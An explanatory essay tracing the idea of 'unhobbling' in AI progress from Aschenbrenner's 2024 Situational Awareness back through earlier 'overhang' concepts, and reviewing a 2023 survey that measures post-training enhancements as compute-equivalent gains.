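# "Unhobbling" as a category of AI progress: where the idea came from and what it covers

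## What "unhobbling" meant in the 2024 essay

"Unhobbling" refers to improvements that let an AI model do more with what it has already learned, rather than gains from training a bigger model or training it more efficiently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, popularized the term in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based this on three drivers of progress: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling. Much of his argument depends on unhobbling, which, unlike the other two, has no trend line or unit of measurement.

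### The basic terms

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pre-training, a long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. This produces the base model. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in May 2024, Schulman explained that a base model can generate text that looks like random web pages, in all sorts of personas. Any training after pre-training is called post-training. Schulman, who led that work at OpenAI, said it has a narrower target, a chat assistant that answers questions and does tasks.

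One base model can therefore become several products. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the raw pre-trained GPT-4 alongside two released versions of it. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base, so a difference in scores might not have come from post-training alone. Any claim about unhobbling needs a comparison between models with the same base.

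Training compute grows so fast that writers count it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. Tenfold growth is 1 OOM, a hundredfold is 2, and threefold is about half of one. The convenience is that multiplications turn into additions, which matters once algorithms enter the picture. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "effective compute" as

effective compute = software × physical compute

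so if one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, better software has contributed 1 OOM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents the same idea as a graph. Plot a model's capability against the compute that went into training it. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain.

This framework predates Aschenbrenner's essay. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined hardware and algorithmic trends to estimate effective compute. The estimate used a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition, with a warning that this figure might not represent AI as a whole. Davidson named Aschenbrenner among those who gave feedback on his *Takeoff speeds report*.

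The measure is meaningful only relative to a chosen yardstick of performance, and it reduces algorithmic progress to one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a model with 10<sup>5</sup> parameters and a factor of ten on one with 10<sup>15</sup>, so no single number describes the gain. Writers also disagree about what to include in the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, counts fine-tuning and prompting methods as increases in effective compute. Aschenbrenner left such methods out of his running total and put them in a separate category.

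### The two drivers with numbers

*Situational Awareness* uses Epoch AI's estimates of physical compute, which put training at about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner estimated the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Over the longer term, training compute for leading systems had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, several times the pace of Moore's law, and he attributed most of that growth to companies spending more.

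His second driver, "algorithmic efficiencies", covers only what he called "within-paradigm" improvements, which produce a better base model for the same compute or the same base model for less. One is the Chinchilla scaling rule, which says to grow a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. He estimated its gain at a factor of three or more. Others are the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, and many small changes to architecture and training recipes. He estimated that all of these together contributed 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The low end allows for the fact that GPT-3 was little more than a scaled-up GPT-2, and for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 finished pre-training in 2022.

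He again assumed 0.5 OOMs a year for the years ahead. That is close to the rate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that better pre-training algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This is 4.3 OOMs in nine years, or just under 0.5 a year. A post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three other estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a fourfold gain a year, and a threefold gain a year. These equal 0.45 to 0.6 OOMs a year, a range that includes the essay's figure.

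Algorithmic efficiency is harder to separate from unhobbling than it appears from the numbers. The most striking example of algorithmic efficiency in *Situational Awareness* is a fall of nearly 1,000 times, in under two years, in the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The starting cost is for Minerva, a Google model that needed 64 attempts and a majority vote to reach that score. The cheaper result is from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial product that had already been through all its post-training, so some of the fall in cost could easily be due to unhobbling. Aschenbrenner warned that savings in running a model may not match savings in training one, but he did not mention this overlap with unhobbling.

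### Three descriptions of the third driver

Aschenbrenner described unhobbling in three separate places, and the descriptions do not pick out quite the same things.

The essay's opening summary describes unhobbling as fixing "obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default". This unlocks latent capabilities (things the model could do under the right conditions but normally doesn't) and gives models tools, which leads to step-changes in usefulness. The section on unhobbling uses the term for algorithmic improvements "beyond just training better base models". These improvements often take only a fraction of the compute used in pre-training. The discussion of efficiency contrasts efficiency gains with unhobbling, which it describes as "paradigm-expanding/application-expanding" progress that unlocks the capabilities of base models.

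His main example satisfies all three. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and for years people used language models this way. Getting the model to write out its working first, as on a scratchpad, removed an obvious handicap with little extra work and let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Other cases fit some of these descriptions but not others. The first description requires that something was holding the model back. The second covers any improvement made after pre-training with few resources, whether or not the model had been held back, and the word "often" means that even the low resource use isn't strictly required. The third is about new uses. The later updates to GPT-4, which according to the essay raised its MATH score from about 50% to 72%, fit the second description but are hard to call an expansion of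 the paradigm.

The bigger split is within the first description, between unlocking an ability and supplying a tool. The ordinary meaning of "hobble" shows the difference. Merriam-Webster's entry for *hobble* defines hobbling a horse as fastening its legs together to keep it from straying, and by extension the verb means to place someone or something under a handicap. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry adds that the device hampers movement without preventing it. Removing the hobble therefore unlocks the horse's existing ability to run and doesn't supply anything new.

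Chain of thought, the scratchpad method, fits that picture, but a calculator doesn't. Connecting a model to a calculator doesn't make the model itself any better at multiplying large numbers, because the correct answers come from the two working together. Aschenbrenner's own comparison was to imagine people forbidden to use calculators or computers. That is a handicap, but it limits the tools people can use rather than their mental abilities.

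It is reasonable to group tool use with unlocking latent abilities. A model benefits from a tool only if it can choose when to use it, give it the right input and interpret the result. Those skills may well be latent in the base model, so tool use usually involves some unlocking too. But the difference matters for forecasting. If an ability is already in the model, developers may need only a prompt or a little fine-tuning to bring it out. If it depends on a tool, someone has to build and connect the tool, and what the tool can do limits the gain.

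Preparing models for long projects sounds much more like teaching a skill than unlocking one or supplying something the model lacks. Aschenbrenner wrote that the model already had most of the raw capabilities and needed to learn only "a few extra skills on top". He was less optimistic in a footnote, where he asked why a model would ever have learned to reason and correct its errors over a month of work, given how little text on the internet records anyone doing so. He concluded that this would take "a new kind of training". In Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel asked why anyone should expect this to be easy when evolution took so long to produce deliberate thinking. Aschenbrenner answered that pre-training had given the models a head start, conceded that the work would not be trivial, and guessed that it would take between six months and three years.

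### What had happened and what had not

*Situational Awareness* lists six kinds of unhobbling that developers had already achieved:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly
- chain of thought
- scaffolding, meaning a program around the model that might have one copy draw up a plan, another propose solutions and another criticise them
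- tools, such as the web browser and the ability to run code in ChatGPT
- context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which had gone from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro
- post-training improvements, meaning the updates to GPT-4 after its release

This list is loose. The last item overlaps with the first, because RLHF is a form of post-training. Context length is also an odd fit, because Aschenbrenner described more context as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", and he describes his second driver in the same terms.

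He then named five ways models were still hobbled in mid-2024. They had no long-term memory. They had only a few limited tools and could not otherwise use a computer. They mostly did not think before answering. They could mostly manage only short exchanges, whereas a colleague might go away for a week and come back with a report. And they were mostly not personalised to the user or their company.

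He then set out three steps that would turn a chatbot into something like a co-worker. The first was to solve the "onboarding problem". He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. He suggested that a very long context might give the model this background. The second was to use more test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, while millions of tokens would equal months. The third was to let models use a computer as a person does, with the same apps, messages and video calls. Together the steps cover all five handicaps, if onboarding includes memory and personalisation.

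The essay lists memory and computer access only as handicaps and future steps, not as achievements. It gives no measured gain for either because there was none to report in June 2024. It therefore supports only a prediction that memory and computer use would improve models, not a claim that they already had. This is easy to misread because the list of achievements includes longer context and a browser inside ChatGPT, which are more limited than long-term memory and full use of a computer.

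### The place of unhobbling in the forecast

The forecast mostly adds together gains in physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). *Situational Awareness* puts the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3.5 to 4 OOMs of physical compute and 1 to 2 of algorithmic efficiency, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. For the four years to the end of 2027, it forecasts 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5. To convey the size of that gain, Aschenbrenner supposed GPT-4 took three months to train and calculated that by the end of 2027 a leading company could train a model of the same level in about a minute. He inferred that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was on the way.

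The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) leans high, since two trends of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to 4 OOMs over four years. To reach 5 with Aschenbrenner's central estimate for algorithms, physical compute would have to grow by 3 OOMs, which meant a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. He called that growth plausible, but considered 2 OOMs very likely.

None of these sums includes unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner described in words instead. He called the gains of the past four years, from base model to chatbot, "major", and expected step-changes in the next four, from chatbot to agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) or "drop-in remote worker". According to its caption, his main graph shows only base models, with unhobblings "not pictured". Early in the essay he proposed to trace all three drivers in units of effective compute, but he later called the third the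 hardest to quantify. He cited other people's measurements (a survey that found gains of 5 to 30 times from such techniques, and METR's tests of GPT-4) and judged the total to be at least roughly similar in size to each of the other two drivers. That may be right, but 5 to 30 times is only 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs per technique, so the gains from several techniques would have to combine to rival the 3.5 to 4 OOMs from physical compute. Aschenbrenner doesn't calculate that total.

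Aschenbrenner did give one conditional estimate of a future gain. A 2021 study of the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of extra training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, 4 OOMs more test-time compute might be worth about 3 OOMs of pre-training compute, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Including this estimate in his graph would have raised his best guess from 5 OOMs to 8. He was probably wise to leave it out, because the evidence came from a board game.

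Still, the conclusion depends on unhobbling, which the graph omits. On his account, more effective compute makes a model smarter but does not by itself enable it to join a company and work alone for weeks. He mentioned that the forecast could fail if unhobbling did not go far enough, leaving the world with "merely expert chatbots". In conversation with Patel, however, he described two paths to agents: scaling, which makes each step more reliable, and unhobbling, which teaches the model to stop and deliberate. In the essay, he expected the second path to need base models somewhat better than GPT-4, though perhaps not by much. He also thought that unhobblings were "likely finite".

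Outsiders can test half of this forecast by estimating how much compute went into a model in 2027 and comparing that with the 3 to 6 OOMs. The other half, "step-changes in utility", is too vague to test this way.

### Where the word came from

The verb "unhobble" was in use by 1904. Wordnik's entry for *unhobbles* quotes Stewart Edward White's *The Mountains*, published that year, on a tenderfoot who unhobbles his horses before putting their halters on. Figurative uses, including for computers, also predate the essay. Wordnik's entry for *unhobbled* quotes a 2007 blog post in which the writer looks forward to schoolchildren one day owning a laptop without the restrictions on the one they were given.

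There is good but not conclusive evidence that Aschenbrenner coined "unhobbling" as a term for a category of AI progress. He introduced it in the essay as "what I'll call 'unhobbling'", which is how people present a label of their own. A few months later, *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said that he "coined the term".

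Aschenbrenner and Patel both use "unhobbling" freely in their podcast, without defining it or saying where it came from. Patel's announcement of the episode on 4 June 2024, which Aschenbrenner reproduced on his own website in *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, includes the line "unhobblings + scaling = 2027 AGI". The podcast isn't an earlier source than the essays, because Patel says at the start that the essays are coming out the same day. But he also mentions dinners at which he, Aschenbrenner and a few others worked out what to ask his guests, so the word may have circulated among friends before anyone published it. Aschenbrenner can fairly be credited with naming the category in print, but it is unknown whether he was the first to say the word.

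Envisioning's glossary entry *Hobbling* (2026) credits the software engineer Boris Cherny with introducing "hobbling" and "unhobbling" together in 2026, although the essay had used "unhobbling" two years earlier. The entry also narrows the meaning to the limits that a product's design places on the model inside it.

The idea behind "unhobbling" was under discussion before June 2024. In an interview published that May, Patel suggested to Schulman that models were already very capable token by token, but that they weren't more useful because they couldn't stay coherent over a long project. He asked whether training on longer tasks would "unlock" that at once. Schulman expected such training to go quite far, but doubted that "this one little thing will unlock all capabilities".

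## The earlier idea of capability overhang

Well before 2024, people who wrote about AI used the word "overhang" for a surplus of something AI progress needs, which sits idle until something else puts it to use. In 2010 the word referred to surplus computing hardware, in 2020 mostly to money for bigger training runs, and by 2022 to unused abilities inside existing models. Unhobbling is closest to that last meaning, but the older ones explain why "overhang" suggests sudden and possibly dangerous change.

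### Hardware waiting for software

In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a conference talk about the "singularity", the idea that human-level AI would set off an explosion in machine intelligence. In a blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg asked whether the hardware or the software for human-level AI would arrive last.

If it is the hardware, someone builds the first human-level AI about as soon as anyone can afford a computer big enough to run it, and it takes up nearly all its builders' computing power. They can't run many copies, so the explosion can go no faster than the supply of new hardware allows.

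If software is the bottleneck, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing insights. When they succeed, they have far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, so they can immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". It means that people who are pessimistic about AI software should expect human-level AI to come late and then take off very abruptly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

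He and Shulman leaned towards software as the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suspected that the key insights have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. The argument is loose because nobody had a good measure of AI progress to compare with the growth in hardware.

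Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, made the same case under the name "computing overhang". They added that the copies might soon outnumber humans and think thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, made the idea better known. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters, lists a bigger hardware overhang, and so a faster intelligence explosion, among the likely effects of faster hardware progress. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference entry by the research group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case. If the software comes before cheap hardware, the first powerful AI will be very expensive, and AI Impacts expected it to be rare as a result.

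In all of this writing, the surplus consists of computers that are being used for something else. The AI system doesn't exist yet, so it can't have hidden abilities.

### Money waiting for someone to spend it

Andy Jones used the word differently in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. By his definition, an overhang exists when people have been able to build transformative AI for quite some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. In this version, what is missing is someone with a large budget who believes the project will work.

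Jones supported this with rough estimates. He put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at $5 million and guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. He argued that a company with that kind of budget could immediately put $1 billion or more into a model 100 times larger. He expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

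He also thought computing could be much cheaper. The $5 million estimate implied about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The cheapest suitable graphics cards would in theory cut this to $25, although he doubted anyone could reach that price.

Jones considered the possible obstacles and dismissed a shortage of training text, because a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens and the world's 130 million books contain more words than that. Another obstacle looks more serious. According to published work on the GPT series, the link between more compute and better performance should break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had already used 3,640, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, so on that estimate there was less than a factor of three left. Jones suspected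 that he was misunderstanding something, or that training on longer passages would raise the limit.

The other serious obstacle was the supply of chips. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project 100 times larger would therefore have taken a whole quarter's sales, and he admitted that several such projects at once could exhaust the supply. So in 2020 it was much clearer that there was spare money than spare hardware.

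Nine months later Jones called his own post "shrill". Events had fallen well short of his fears, and he now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months of the post was very unlikely. He still believed that the budgets existed, but persuading the people who controlled them was much harder than he had thought. Going by the Epoch AI estimates that Aschenbrenner used, GPT-4 took roughly 27 to 130 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI released it 32 months after Jones's post. Jones was about right on what companies could afford but wrong about how soon one of them would pay for it. Branwen had seen the same room for growth but doubted that many organisations would change their approach, and his forecast was better.

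GPT-3 also exposed a gap in Sandberg's argument. Jones estimated that the model could write about 500 pages for a dollar, so the $5 million spent on training it would have paid for 2.5 billion pages. The chips a company uses to train such a model can then run a great many copies of it. A commenter on Jones's post called this the "neural net overhang". If human-level AI turns out to be a large neural network, its builders will have spare computing power even if hardware was the last thing they needed.

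By 2023 the word had so many meanings that Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, advised people to define it or stop using it. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considered this definition useless because the amount of hardware needed depends entirely on the methods people have, and with good enough methods it would be very little. He preferred to say that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, which is close to Jones's meaning but very different from Sandberg's. One commenter objected that the older question still made sense, because researchers might be one or two easy insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs already use.

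### Abilities that nobody has found yet

Early users of GPT-3 found unused capability in the model itself. OpenAI had only trained it to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. How much people could do with it therefore depended a lot on what they thought to type.

Branwen got poems, jokes and mostly working JavaScript tutorials out of GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he urged readers to look at such samples, because they could not have predicted this range from the standard benchmark scores. He also argued that bad prompts and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens had made those scores too low, especially in arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. This was already the central claim behind unhobbling, that a model has abilities that the usual way of using it doesn't bring out. But samples are weak evidence for this claim,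 because they show only that a model can do something at least once, not how reliably it can do it.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, turned this experience into a general argument. As developers scale up a model, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve that they can calculate in advance. Its performance on many tasks also tends to improve. In one of the paper's experiments, for instance, larger language models worked better as simple recommendation systems, with very little explicit training data. This predictability makes it safer to invest in larger models, but investors still can't predict which particular abilities a model will have. The paper gives two reasons for this.

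Particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. This jump isn't an overhang, because those tests showed no sign that the small models had an undiscovered skill at addition.

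The other reason is that people can type anything into a language model. Nobody can try every input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to enter the right input. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that even after training, a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities, and that larger models are harder to characterise than smaller ones. This does describe an overhang, because the model already has the ability before anyone finds an input that elicits it.

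They asked language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the same prompts that an earlier study had given to human volunteers. They opposed any real use of language models for this task, but chose it to show how a harmful ability can emerge in an area where nobody is looking.

Their other example fits less well. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. People already knew that GPT-3 could discuss other topics, so the surprise was that fine-tuning hadn't confined it to role-playing. Nobody can check the claim that people may be unaware of "most" of a model's capabilities, because there is no way to count them.

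Jones co-wrote the paper with others, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark wrote that it had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. He said neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He expected people to discover it collectively over the following years, and pointed out that until then nobody would know the full range of possible misuse either.

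Nobody can measure this kind of overhang while it lasts. Each discovery shows that the overhang was at least that large. If the discoveries stop, the model may have no hidden capabilities left, or people may not have tried the right things. Jones, by contrast, could compare the cost of training a model with a company's budget.

### Planning ability waiting for a scaffold

*The Agency Overhang*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after GPT-4's release, describes an obvious gap between the model's strong performance on many tasks that people can do quickly and its poor performance on long plans with many steps. The post uses "agency" to mean the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a programme of cancer research.

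Programmers were already trying to close this gap. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were scaffolds that let GPT-4 prompt itself repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. According to *The Agency Overhang*, language models have "lots of latent planning ability" that such a program can draw out by splitting the work into separate jobs. For example, the model might write notes to a memory and read them back later, or judge whether its last action had worked. Here the surplus is the model's skill at short tasks, which the scaffold would put to use.

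If this is right, testing a model on its own for dangerous abilities isn't enough, because the same model might do much more in a good scaffold. Programmers were also building scaffolds that worked with any model, so each improvement could carry over to the next model. A model that was good at programming might even write better scaffolds for itself, without a large training run. People had already tried this with AutoGPT, although according to the post, models with scaffolds were still far worse than human programmers.

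At the time there was little evidence that scaffolds could unlock much extra capability. The post concedes that it was unclear how far they could take GPT-4. One commenter who had tested AutoGPT was more confident. He thought a longer context window and some small refinements would stop it from getting stuck in loops, and it would then plan very well. In 2025, people still disagreed about how much overhang scaffolds release.

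The concept also blurs the difference between abilities a model has but doesn't use and abilities it lacks. *The Agency Overhang* allows that the gap might close through new training methods, new kinds of data or new architectures instead of scaffolds. But if a model can plan only after a new kind of training, it lacked that ability before. Adding one missing skill to an otherwise powerful system could still make it dangerous very quickly, but this is a different worry from Clark's, which was about abilities the model already had. Aschenbrenner's remark that models needed only "a few extra skills on top" is ambiguous in the same way.

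### Whether to use an overhang up

Some people who worried about AI argued for developing it as fast as possible, so that surplus hardware would not build up and make later progress more sudden. The most capable systems would then always need a large share of the world's computers, and no single breakthrough could unleash thousands of very fast AIs at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out this argument and calls it "suicidal". The page objects that nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems (make them reliably do what people want), so even gradual progress towards them would end badly.

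The opposite policy is to hold AI development back, and the usual objection is that this lets an overhang build up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a government that restricts the compute used for training. Faster progress follows later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if progress can then catch up with where it would otherwise have been. A limit that governments relaxed slowly, or one that deprived the field of years of experience it couldn't quickly make up, wouldn't have this effect.

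Both conditions are easier to meet for abilities a model already has. Making up for lost training runs takes chips, money and months, while making up for lost work on prompts or scaffolds takes access to the model and perhaps a few weeks. A ban on such work would also be much harder to enforce. *The Agency Overhang* notes that members of the public could run open-ended experiments with AI agents, and that within a day of AutoGPT's release someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. So if developers kept training larger models but put off drawing out their abilities, they would have good reason to expect a sharp jump later.

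To keep the overhang from growing, the post recommends a pause in training more powerful language models. It explicitly rejects rushing to build agents. Researchers would start with weak models such as GPT-3, study how goals form in agents built on them, and move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only once they understood the results. This would limit the overhang without using it up, but every leading developer would have to stop training more powerful models, and the post has no plan for getting them to do so.

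### What the 2024 essay took over

Aschenbrenner kept the word "overhang" alongside "unhobbling". *Situational Awareness* speaks of a "test-time compute overhang" and an "agency-overhang". The second term matches the name of the 2023 post, apart from the hyphen, though that doesn't show he took it from there. The "test-time compute overhang" combines two older ideas. The surplus is computing power, as it was for Sandberg, because companies could afford to let a model think for far longer than the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently. But putting that surplus to use would take a skill inside the model, the ability to keep a line of thought going.

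An overhang is a stock of unused ability or resources, and unhobbling means drawing on it. Training a better base model can add to the stock even without any unhobbling. This helps make sense of Aschenbrenner's remark that unhobblings are "likely finite". Any one model's stock must run out at some point, but the next base model may bring a new one, and old techniques could then produce gains again.

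Not every overhang calls for unhobbling, though. Aschenbrenner wrote about "obvious" handicaps, which an engineer can set out to fix, while Clark's overhang consisted of abilities that nobody knew about. A user who finds one of those abilities with an ordinary prompt reduces the overhang without fixing anything. And some unhobbling, such as connecting a model to a calculator, mostly adds something from outside the model instead of drawing on an overhang.

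## The 2023 survey of post-training enhancements

Six months before Aschenbrenner's essay, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to quantify gains of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Tom Davidson wrote the Open Philanthropy report that defined effective compute, and one of his three co-authors, Pablo Villalobos, worked at Epoch AI. The paper reviews fourteen examples of what it calls "post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that improve a model after its initial development. Many of these techniques, such as a better prompt or a program that runs the model in a loop, involve no training.

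Other writers already had names for parts of this. An earlier survey by Grégoire Mialon and others called some of these techniques "augmentations", and a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI briefly discussed "post-deployment enhancements", which Davidson and his co-authors treated as a subset of their own category. They sorted the techniques into five types:

- tool enhancements, which teach a model to use something like a web browser
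- prompting enhancements, which change the text that goes into the model, for instance by adding a solved example
- scaffolding enhancements, programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice enhancements, which generate several candidate answers and pick one
- data enhancements, which produce more or better data for fine-tuning

The types overlap, since a scaffold often generates several candidate answers too.

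### The compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare ten extra percentage points on a maths test with ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and his co-authors therefore converted every improvement into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain or CEG, takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
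3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = *C′*/*C*.

If an enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The definition assumes that developers trained all the models compute-optimally, so that no plain model trained with less compute could have reached the same score.

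The third step is the hardest because Davidson and his co-authors ran no experiments. They worked from scores in other people's papers, which rarely include a plain model of exactly the right size. So they looked for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. The larger model would need even more training compute to catch up, so the ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the CEG. This is why many of their values have a "greater than" sign.

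Toolformer is a good example. Its makers took GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Training GPT-J had taken about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and at the usual six operations per parameter per token this comes to

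2,000 × 128 × 1,024 × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 6 ≈ 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

or roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-J, so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG on those benchmarks above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a version of Meta's OPT model that had taken 7 times its compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translator to call. The same enhancement therefore has a CEG anywhere from 1 to more than 20, depending on the task.

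Even the lower bound of "more than 20" is uncertain. GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different families and were trained on different data, so some of the difference in their scores may have nothing to do with tools. GPT-3 was also far from compute-optimal. OpenAI trained every size of it on the same 300 billion tokens, which doesn't fit the Chinchilla rule. A better-trained model without tools could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so the true CEG could be below 20.

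### What the techniques gained and what they cost

Davidson and his co-authors also estimated the one-time cost of any fine-tuning each technique requires and the extra cost it adds each time someone runs the model.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (plain model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | > 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
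| WebGPT (a web browser) | > 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | > 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | < 3.3% | < 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | > 26 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | > 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Agents (LATS) | > 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
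| Verification | > 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |

Setting up these techniques takes very little compute, but some of them shift compute from training to use. In verification, the model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a copy of the model fine-tuned as a verifier rates each one. This way, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that gave a single answer. LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions as branches of a tree, helped GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The gain of 10 for LATS rests on outside estimates of how much compute OpenAI used to train the two models.

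In AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, a small model that could generate a million candidate programs beat a larger one limited to a thousand, although the larger one had taken about 100 times the training compute. This trade-off between sampling and training compute is not far from the one in the Hex study that Aschenbrenner relied on, and it comes from a language model. But AlphaCode could run its candidates against example tests and discard the failures, which is impossible for most tasks people give a chatbot.

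The compute estimates also leave out human labour. One technique improved on verification by having people check every step of a solution, not only the final answer. Davidson and his co-authors estimated that it used a one-time amount of compute equal to 0.001% of training compute, but it also needed 800,000 human labels, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

The gain from chain of thought is the most uncertain. The figure of 9 comes from PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was undertrained for its size. This makes the largest model without chain of thought look worse than it should and inflates the CEG. In an appendix, Davidson and his co-authors repeated the estimate with data on Anthropic models that they expected to be better trained. On seven of eight benchmarks, the CEG was only 1.2 to 2, partly because these benchmarks were less mathematical than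 the original ones. Even so, the CEG of chain of thought, Aschenbrenner's main example of unhobbling, may range from nine to barely above one, depending on the model and the task.

### Where the measure breaks down

On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, chain of thought raised the score of the model with 175 billion parameters by more than ten percentage points. Yet the calculated CEG was 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought did as much harm as a 20-fold cut in training compute. This figure is meaningless because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the one with 52 billion, so the fitted curve sloped the wrong way.

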